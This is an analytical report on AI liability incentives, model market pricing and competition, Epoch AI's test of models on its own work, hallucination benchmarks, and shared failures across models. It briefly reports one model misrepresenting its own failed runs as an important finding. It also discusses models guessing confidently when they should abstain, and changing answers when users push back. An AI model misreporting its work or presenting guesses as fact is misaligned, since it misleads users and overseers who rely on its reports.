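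Suppose an AI supplier earns $80,000 a year from one group of customers, and its service's mistakes cost them $200,000. Better testing would prevent all the mistakes and cost $50,000. If the supplier has to pay for only a tenth of the losses, it will skip the testing and pay $20,000 in compensation. If it has to pay for all of them, it will buy the testing and keep $30,000. But if it earned only $40,000 from this group and had to pay for all the losses, it would drop these customers, because it would lose $10,000 even with the testing. That could leave them worse off if they had no good alternative.

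Nolla fits the critics' account in part. It says it chose acne because it is well understood and low-risk, and its service turns away the patients whose treatment could do the most harm. Doctronic's drug list has also shrunk, dropping butalbital (a headache drug) and flecainide (a heart drug). However, the state approves the limits in these pilots, so they don't show what either company would have done if liability had been its only constraint.

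Narrow limits needn't be permanent, since Nolla can earn lighter supervision by performing well and the state could later allow it to treat more kinds of patients. A supplier that faces only the risk of lawsuits has no such reward for proving that its product is reliable, although it may get cheaper insurance if insurers can measure that reliability.

Invented citations are evidence against a simple link between liability and reliability. Developers seem to have paid little or nothing for them, yet Charlotin thinks better models are the main reason the number of cases is falling. Competition for customers could explain the improvement. Lawyers do pay, but the number of American cases involving them rose each year, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Growing use of AI probably accounts for much of that rise, and without penalties there might have been more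 cases. Still, the typical penalty is a weak incentive by itself. If courts caught one invented citation in ten, a $3,000 fine would average $300 per invented citation, less than some lawyers charge for an hour. The risk to a lawyer's licence and reputation probably matters more.

Making people pay for mistakes also does little good when they can't prevent them. A lawyer can look up every case before filing, but someone without legal training may not know where to look or how to tell whether a real case supports the argument, and a larger fine won't change that. The developer can reduce invented citations for all users at once, or build in a search of real court records, so making the developer bear some of the cost could achieve more.

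Penalties can also tempt people to hide failures. Nolla loses the freedom to issue prescriptions without prior review if it reports a severe reaction, so it has a reason to interpret "severe" narrowly. Utah tries to counter this by auditing the companies' figures and writing agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a doctor. Courts give lawyers a more direct reason to be honest. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the false cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them, and the court called it a coverup.

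## How buyers choose between similar models

In the last full week of November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to dozens of companies' models through a single connection. Their share had been 31% a year earlier. Yet closed models, which cost more per token on average, still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

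### The move to cheaper models

Closed models had 22% to 27% of tokens in November, and their customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token as users of open-weight models. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) collected OpenRouter's daily figures from early August to mid-September. About 80% of the volume went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more. Claude Fable 5.2, at $8, falls in that higher price range.

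A cheap model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, led OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December. It processed 77.8 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which was fourth. Neither Fable nor OpenAI's Astra was in the top ten.

Use of closed models on OpenRouter grew even as their share of tokens fell. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Between those weeks, closed models' weekly total grew from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion, though this includes cheaper closed models as well as the most advanced ones. Most of the change in share came from new work that went to open-weight models.

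Agents sent 79% of the tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so sending the same 80,000 tokens 50 times adds 4 million to the count. Token shares therefore exaggerate how much of the useful work cheap models do. Hosts can store repeated text and charge, on average, about an eighth of the normal input price for it.

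The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November, but this reflects a switch to cheaper models and more repeated text as well as price cuts. The average price for agents fell from $1.00 per million tokens to $0.12 by early November, while the average for people, who repeat much less text, fell from $0.82 to $0.41.

OpenAI cut its prices in November. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and the price of stored input fell by 60%. Buyers who were satisfied with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model in September, could also switch to the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which kept its predecessor's price. According to Artificial Analysis, Sol scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at around 15% of the cost per task. The match isn't perfect, since Sol did slightly worse than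 its predecessor as a coding agent, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers more often.

Business spending also suggests resistance to the highest prices. The financial technology company Ramp examined payments by 70,000 businesses and found that Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of their spending on Anthropic, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. The Financial Times first reported the data, according to Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*. But Fable 5 was new, and Anthropic had withdrawn it for almost three weeks in June, so some businesses may not have had time to adopt it.

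### Buyers the figures miss

OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". It handles 250 trillion tokens a week, or about 36 trillion a day. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was already processing over 40 trillion a day in August, according to SemiAnalysis.

The figures leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscribers, companies that buy directly from a model developer or through a cloud provider, and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Developers who choose a routing service probably care more about price than most buyers do, and they can switch more easily. In the week to 7 December, use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65% and use of Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 46%. A bank with a year-long contract and a formal approval process could hardly switch models that fast.

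Ramp's data cover a wider range of businesses, but only those that use Ramp. They also measure spending rather than usage, so a company that moved half its tasks to a model that costs a tenth as much would still appear to rely mostly on the expensive one.

### How competition lowers prices, and how sellers resist it

Suppose two companies' models are equally good, and each answer costs either company 2 cents to produce. If one charges 10 cents, the other can take its customers by charging 9. The first can reply with 8, and the price keeps falling until it is close to 2 cents. At that price neither company recovers what it spent on training.

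The closest real case to identical competing models is an open-weight model with many hosts. Hosts don't pay for the training, and a competitor can offer the same weights the next day. The number of hosting companies on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 over the year. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, argues that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities. If a program picks a model for each request, a model developer can't rely on customers' habits to keep their business.

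Sellers can avoid this price war if their models do hard tasks that others can't, or if the surrounding product is better. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on its benchmarks, but that users had a better experience with Anthropic's model and its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since the tool's general release in May 2025. In August, SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored higher on similar benchmarks. They attributed part of their preference to Anthropic's products, and thought public benchmarks were a poor guide to real work.

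Switching costs protect sellers too. If a company must spend $20,000 rewriting and retesting its prompts to save $1,000 a month, it needs 20 months to recover the money, and both models would probably be obsolete by then. A routing service lowers the technical part of this cost, but the company still has to test whether the new model handles its tasks properly.

Trust and distribution matter most to buyers who can't easily judge quality. A hospital that has already approved a cloud provider's security and privacy terms may use whichever models that provider offers, even if a cheaper model is available elsewhere. An office worker may use the assistant that comes with the word processor.

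### When a more accurate model is worth the money

Suppose one model makes undetected errors on 4% of tasks and another on 6%, and the better one costs $0.50 more per task. The better model is worth the extra money if

loss per error × (0.06 − 0.04) > $0.50

which means that an error must cost more than $25. Over 1,000 tasks, the better model costs an extra $500 and prevents 20 errors.

| Task | Loss per error | Loss prevented per 1,000 tasks | Gain from the better model |
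|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling product photos | $1 | $20 | −$480 |
| Answering a delivery question | $25 | $500 | $0 |
| Approving a supplier's invoice | $400 | $8,000 | $7,500 |

Both models can therefore find buyers. A shop might even use the cheaper one for its photos and the better one for its invoices. The market then splits by how much an error would cost the buyer, which could explain why cheap models process most of the tokens while expensive ones bring in most of the revenue.

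As the cheaper model improves, fewer tasks justify paying a premium for the better one. If the cheaper model's error rate falls to 4.5%, an error must cost more than $100 before the better model is worth its premium. The better model's seller could bring that threshold back to $25 by cutting the premium to 12.5 cents. Convergence therefore puts downward pressure on prices even when one model remains better.

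Human checking has a similar effect. If a reviewer catches 80% of either model's errors at little cost, only a fifth of them do any harm, and the threshold rises from $25 to $125. But if the work needs a lot of correction, the reviewer's time can cost more than the model. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 at its highest setting averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. If a company pays its reviewers $60 an hour, an extra half hour spent fixing a free competitor's work would cost $30, which is more than Fable's price for the task.

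O'Shei recommends sending work to the most expensive models only when cheaper ones get stuck. If the cheap model costs $0.10 per task, the expensive one $0.60, and a fifth of tasks need both, the average cost is $0.22. The saving depends on noticing when the cheap model has failed. This is easy if a program won't run, but much harder if a report contains a believable false number.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer pays for the errors. A company that bears only a tenth of its customers' losses has no financial reason to choose the better model until an error costs $250. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) notes that the routing data can't distinguish developers who use cheap models efficiently from those whose customers pay for the mistakes.

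Few buyers know the error rates they would need to choose between similar models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 6%, a buyer would have to grade each model's output on about 1,900 tasks, or perhaps fewer if both models did the same tasks. Buyers can see the price immediately, which gives it an advantage over reliability in many decisions.

### The commodity debate

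Those who expect models to become commodities point out that open-weight models are now good enough for most work. SemiAnalysis considers GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Selland connects the use of low-priced models with "overshooting", the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for when a market leader's product improves beyond what mainstream customers can use. Those customers then stop paying for further improvement, and sellers have to compete on price or convenience.

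The opposing argument is that buyers use better models for harder work. Each time open-weight developers caught up, a new kind of model reopened the gap. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. By then the leading companies had released better reasoning models, and agents soon created a new market. Many experts see Claude Opus 4.5 as the start of that market, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it in 4.8 months.

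Hard tasks still separate the leaders from most other models. ORGWorld tested 18 models as agents in simulated nine-hour workdays, with changing responsibilities and rules they had to follow without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 other models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). A buyer who needs an agent to work alone all day can't replace Fable with a typical cheap model.

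The two sides agree more than they seem to. Kan and colleagues, who built GDPx, concede that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and they expect AI's economic effect to become more concentrated in a few fields. The leading companies could therefore lose most of the volume and still earn most of the money, as has happened on OpenRouter.

Whether a lead will last long enough to pay for itself is still in dispute. Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a model and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until a rival catches up. It needs a ten-month lead to recover its money. With a five-month lead, it loses $1 billion unless customers stay for other reasons. According to SemiAnalysis, the time to catch up is halving with each era, but this is based on only three eras, and Epoch AI's broader index shows no such decline in the average lag. OpenRouter's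 figures can't settle the question because they show what customers paid, not what the models cost to develop.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether leading models could do its employees' jobs. This test resembles a buyer's decision more than a public ranking does, because Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its own staff.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

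Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. They explain that this isn't 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch AI would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee.

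Some of the mistakes would have mattered a lot if nobody had caught them. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an employee given the same task made a simple one.

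The best closed models did fairly well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that. Open-weight models may be good enough for most requests on OpenRouter but still a poor choice for this kind of office work.

Newer models didn't change the main result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested these two models and four others in November on real tasks from its work, and that none met its standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

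The October test understates how much of Epoch AI's work the models can do. The researchers removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score may stay low even as models take over more of the work. The test also covers only eleven tasks at one research organisation, which is too few to draw strong conclusions about other employers.

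### Whether buyers reward reliability and safety

Epoch AI's decision to start automating its chart-making is a small example of a buyer rewarding reliability. It did so when a model could produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and it has not handed over work in which a model meets only 65% of the requirements. SemiAnalysis thinks experts valued Opus 4.5 for its reliability, even though a competitor had better benchmark scores. Both organisations study AI, so they are probably better at noticing failures than most buyers.

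Little independent evidence exists on how buyers in general choose between models. Usage and spending records show which model a customer chose, but not why. A biologist who leaves Fable for a cheaper model may want to save money or avoid refusals. A company that pays extra for Claude may value its accuracy, its coding tools or its developer's reputation for safety. Procurement records would be more informative if they showed each bidder's scores for price, accuracy and safety, and whether a safer bidder ever beat a cheaper one.

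Buyers have a clear reason to pay for safety that protects them, such as an agent that doesn't delete files without permission. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons mainly protects everyone else, and buyers may notice it only when it blocks a harmless request. Even a well-informed buyer who considered only its own interests would pay too little for the filter.

Buyers have trouble comparing how often agents fail in rare but serious ways. A short trial of two agents will probably reveal no such failures, even if one agent is five times as likely as the other to delete something important. The safer agent's developer may have spent a lot to make it safer, but buyers have no evidence of this and may choose the cheaper agent. Independent tests could provide that evidence, but only if they resemble the buyers' own work and buyers see the results before choosing.

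## How often models guess when they do not know

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis tested leading models on difficult factual questions. Among the questions each model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Yet Astra, Opus 5.5 and Carbon are within 3 points of one another on the firm's overall index.

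### How the test works

The test, AA-Omniscience, covers facts that only an expert would be likely to know, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions, and people only reviewed and validated the results (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The agent took facts from official documentation and other authoritative publications and turned them into questions with short, exact answers. It removed questions that leading models found too easy, and rewrote or dropped vague ones. For example, a question about which case dealt with a certain point of contract law had several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020.

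The tested model has no documents or web search. It is told to give only the answer, but also that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model marks the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the energy content of a fuel is 24.8 units, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, that counts as not attempted.

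Some of the marking rules are debatable. If a model says it does not know but names two possible answers, the reply counts as not attempted, so a model can hedge without a penalty. A model that writes "1.5" when the answer is software version 1.5.0 is marked wrong. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit OpenAI's models, which makes the test a less likely explanation for OpenAI's high rate of guessing.

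Three scores come from the marks. If R, P, W and N are the numbers of right, partially right, wrong and unattempted answers,

accuracy = R / (R + P + W + N)

hallucination rate = W / (P + W + N)

net score = 100 × (R − W) / (R + P + W + N)

A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 20% and a net score of 40.

The hallucination rate differs from the share of answers that are false, which in this example is 17% (10 of 60). The rate can rise even when a model makes no new mistakes. Suppose the next version correctly answers 20 of the 40 questions that the old one declined, and still gets the same 10 wrong. It is plainly the better model, but its rate rises to 33% (10 of 30).

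A low rate can be just as misleading, since a model that declines nearly every question will have one. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A model that refused every question would have a net score of 0, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The best of those scored 4.8.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which removes the easiest questions and those already public, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions, each of which a model answers once. Net scores were 2 points lower on average than on the first version, with a median difference of 0.6, so they can still be roughly compared with older results.

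Artificial Analysis also published a new sample of questions for developers to use. Across 86 models, scores on the sample correlated at 0.991 with scores on the private questions. This is weak evidence about whether developers have trained on published questions, because the firm had adjusted the sample to match the private set. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have been trained on the public ones.

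### The results in autumn 2026

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 44–67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 4–5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

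Some of these figures are calculated from others. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If its accuracy is a, then a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, so a is about 65%. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is calculated from its accuracy and net score in the same way. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy second to Fable 5.2's, so it falls between the accuracies of the two Claude models.

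Chance can't explain the gap between Google's models and the others. With 3,000 questions, Carbon's rate of 11% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. But the rate by itself exaggerates how much worse Fable 5.2 is. Its hallucination rate is higher than that of Opus 5.5, yet it gave fewer wrong answers overall because it knew more. (Fable's figures include answers from the weaker model that takes over when a safeguard blocks a question.)

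Carbon's rate also varies with the effort setting, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort, so buyers who pay for more reasoning may also get more guesses. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that training older models to reason step by step made them worse at declining questions that had no answer. This may be because a model that reasons for longer can construct a plausible case for a guess.

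Size doesn't seem to determine how much a model guesses. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models knew more facts but did not consistently guess less. Developers' choices probably matter more, because how much one company's models guess can change a lot within about a year. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on the first version of the test, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

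### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining is worth 0. A model with a probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) on average by answering. That is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

Here c is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If c is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If c is 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. If c is 0, as in a pub quiz that takes no points off for wrong answers, every guess is worth making.

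Abstaining can also do harm, as when a doctor in an emergency loses time looking up a dose that the model declined to give. If abstaining carries a penalty of s, the threshold falls to (c − s) / (1 + c). With c at 3, a penalty of 1 for the delay lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%.

The same reasoning can compare whole models. For a model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h, the average value per question is

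a − c(1 − a)h

A model with 60% accuracy and a 59% hallucination rate gives 10 more right answers per 100 questions than a model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, but also about 21.6 more wrong ones. The two are equally valuable when c is 10 / 21.6, meaning a wrong answer does about 0.46 times as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, the more cautious model is the better choice.

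The measured figures give the following values per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is missing because its accuracy is known only as a range.

| Model | c = 0.25 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 57 | 53 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is best when c is below about 2.8, Carbon when it is between about 2.8 and 4, and Argon when it is higher, though rounding in the published figures makes the boundary near 4 uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Carbon break even at about 0.6. Fable suits someone who wants suggestions to check later. Argon suits someone who will act on every answer without checking, in a job where mistakes are very serious, even though its knowledge covers only half the material.

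The boundary between Carbon and Argon also illustrates the rule for single answers. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong ones. Those extra answers are therefore right 80% of the time, which is the threshold when c is 4.

All of this assumes that each model guesses equally often whatever the penalty for a mistake. The test's instructions don't give the size of the penalty, and a model might decline more questions if they specified that a mistake loses nine points.

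### Whether ordinary scoring teaches models to guess

Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech gave an influential explanation of why models guess in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Their explanation starts with pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

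Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it does not know the answer, but the researchers argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that admits ignorance has none. Developers who want high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

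OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but by the formula above it is the better model only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the benefit of a right one.

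Kalai and colleagues don't think extra hallucination tests will solve the problem while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They propose changing the main benchmarks and stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. The instructions for a question might be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. For any confidence threshold t, the matching penalty is t / (1 − t). A tester could then change the threshold and see whether the model adjusts.

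AA-Omniscience follows this advice only in part, since it penalises mistakes but its instructions to the model don't state the size of the penalty. A model that declines whenever it is less than 80% sure is following those instructions sensibly, but it scores lower than one that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. The test does, however, count towards the Intelligence Index, a widely read general ranking. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and the share of missed questions on which the model didn't give a wrong answer makes up another 5%.

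That second component can lower a top-ranked model's score when the model learns more answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the test's questions, all of which it now declines. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by fewer missed questions. The higher rate would subtract about 0.14 points. Scoring wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this problem.

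Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected to the proposal on commercial grounds in *The Conversation* in 2025, arguing that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, and that estimating confidence properly requires expensive extra computation. If so, developers have a reason to encourage guessing regardless of what benchmarks reward. Human raters who prefer confident answers could also encourage guessing during post-training.

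Google's recent models are evidence partly against this objection and partly for the researchers' theory. Argon declines to answer about half the questions on AA-Omniscience, and Google released it anyway. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gain on the overall index partly to fewer hallucinations, so Google benefited from a ranking that rewards abstention. Whether the ranking influenced how Google trained the model is unknown.

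OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of 81% in 2025. The rate fell to 50% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, more than a year after OpenAI's researchers had published their diagnosis. Part of the latest rise may be due to the model's greater knowledge, because the rate is calculated only over the questions it misses, and there are now fewer of them.

A more direct test is to change the reward during training. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave models one reward for a right answer, a lower one for abstaining and the lowest for a wrong answer. These models gave fewer wrong answers than models whose reward only distinguished right from wrong answers. This supports the claim that scoring can teach a model to guess or abstain, but it doesn't prove that benchmark scores are the main reason commercial models guess.

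### Whether stated confidence predicts errors

Abstention is different from calibration. A calibrated model might correctly assign its answer a 30% chance of being right and give it anyway, while a badly calibrated one might decline questions it could have answered. AA-Omniscience can't distinguish these cases because it collects only answers, so a model can't report, for example, that it is 60% confident in the answer 1962. The results also don't show how many of the questions Argon declined it would have answered correctly.

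Post-training can damage calibration, but it does not have to. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training but less closely after post-training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues rewarded models for stating accurate confidence as well as for right answers, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

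Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that calibration had improved in newer models but discrimination had not, at least on general tasks. The rule for when to answer requires both. A model that is 70% confident in every answer would answer every question when c is 1 and none when c is 9.

Artificial Analysis has a newer test that scores confidence directly, the Decision Index. It is mainly for "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. If p is the probability of the chosen option, and r is 1 when that option is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for a question is

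50 × (1 + r − (p − r)²)

A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 9.5, and a wrong answer with 20% confidence scores 48. The formula comes from a choice like the one above. A right answer is worth 100, a wrong one is worth 0, and passing the question to someone else is worth a guaranteed amount in between. The model answers only if its confidence, as a percentage, is higher than that amount, and the score is the average result over all possible amounts. The score therefore tests a model's confidence across every penalty for error, whereas the net score in AA-Omniscience uses only c = 1.

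The score still depends much more on accuracy than on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident scores 74.5 on average. A model with the same accuracy that is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the rest, and is right at those rates, scores 76.5. That is only 2 points more, even though its user knows which half to check. The first model could gain the same 2 points by answering about three more questions per 100 correctly. A buyer who cares about finding errors should therefore look at calibration and discrimination separately.

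### Search, long tasks and persistent users

AA-Omniscience measures what a model remembers, but many products let the model search the web. Searching could reverse the ranking. Suppose each model searched exactly when it would otherwise have abstained, and found the right answer 90% of the time. Argon would then be right on about 93% of the questions, Carbon on 92%, Fable 5.2 on 87% and Opus 5.5 on 81%. The models that guess would gain least because they would rarely search. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, and some search even when they are confident.

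Remembered knowledge still matters when a model can search, because the model has to know what to look for. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "MCP" as "Multi Client Persistence" and searches for that instead of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. They suggest that models with modest knowledge but few hallucinations may suit products with search, since they can use search for questions they can't answer from memory.

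Small error rates add up over long tasks, and an agent may build later steps on an early mistake. Harvey LAB-AA, another benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, is closer to this kind of work. It has 120 private legal tasks, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

The rates also don't carry over to everyday questions. Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions, all in English and many from American and British sources, so a model will know far more of the answers to what most people ask. But Artificial Analysis also told the models that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. Most people don't give a chatbot that instruction, and without it a model might guess more often on the questions it can't answer.

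AA-Omniscience also doesn't include any pushback after the model responds. In *Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023), models that were challenged after answering changed their answers 46% of the time on average and became less accurate. Those models are long obsolete, and the experiment concerned answers rather than refusals, but a similar test would be easy to run on abstentions. After a model declines a question, the tester could ask for its best guess, then count how many guesses are wrong and how many come with a warning. A clearly labelled guess is a reasonable reply, but presenting it as fact would mislead the user, even though AA-Omniscience had recorded an abstention.

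## Whether other models can reveal a model's failures

A model that guesses when it should abstain gives its user no sign that the answer is wrong. The user can put the same question to other companies' models and compare the answers, but this fails if all of those models are wrong too. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (June 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics questions and found 17 that every model got wrong.

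### Questions that defeat every model

The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A scheme that ends by choosing one of the models' answers can't have an accuracy above 1 − β, because when every model is wrong, there is no right answer to choose. This limit applies to majority votes, to routers, which pick a model for each question, and to cascades, which try a cheap model first and a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain.

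In the mathematics test, β, the share of questions that all 67 models got wrong, was 5.2%. A perfect choice among the models' answers would therefore have scored 94.8%, only 11.2 percentage points above the best single model's 83.6%.

| Test | Models | Questions all got wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
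| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |

The intervals are wide because each rate depends on only a few questions. The table also can't show which subject is hardest for models, because the groups of models differ in size. Adding a model to a group can lower the all-wrong rate but can't raise it, so a larger group might have solved some of the programming problems that all 18 models got wrong.

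Both science tests drew on GPQA Diamond, and Chen removed the answer options for the free-response version. Answer options make it very unlikely that every model is wrong. If 18 models each picked one of four options at random, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was right, but nobody could tell which guesses were right. A low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any model knows the answer.

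The 12.7% all-wrong rate on free-response questions depends on the grading. Five models voted on whether each answer matched the reference answer, and the majority decided. The rate would have been 3.8% if one vote had been enough to accept an answer, and 24.1% if all five had been required. Chen could use only the 79 questions for which all 18 models had gradable answers. The models did worse on the excluded questions, so the true rate is probably higher than 12.7%.

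A faulty answer key can also cause every model to be marked wrong. In the programming test, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose known solution passed the grader. For mathematics, Chen compared final answers with a key, which doesn't offer the same protection. Chen also left out versions of models designed for long reasoning, which might have solved some of the 17 questions, but the group included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, all leading models at the time.

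### What correlations between pairs miss

Researchers usually measure shared mistakes by comparing two models at a time, as Kim and colleagues did for 350 models and Goel and colleagues did using the CAPA metric. Chen showed that such comparisons can't determine how often three or more models all get the same question wrong. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, and their errors follow one of two patterns.

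| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. The correlation between any two models' errors is therefore zero in both. Yet the all-wrong rate is 0% in pattern 1 and 25% in pattern 2.

Chen used the correlations between pairs of models to predict that all the models would be wrong on about 2% of mathematics questions. The observed rate was 5.2%, roughly 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4 times. The prediction was accurate for groups of two models and became steadily worse as the groups grew.

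This would happen if a few questions defeat nearly every model. Let s be the share of such questions, and e each model's chance of an independent error on the others. For m models,

all-wrong rate = s + (1 − s)eᵐ

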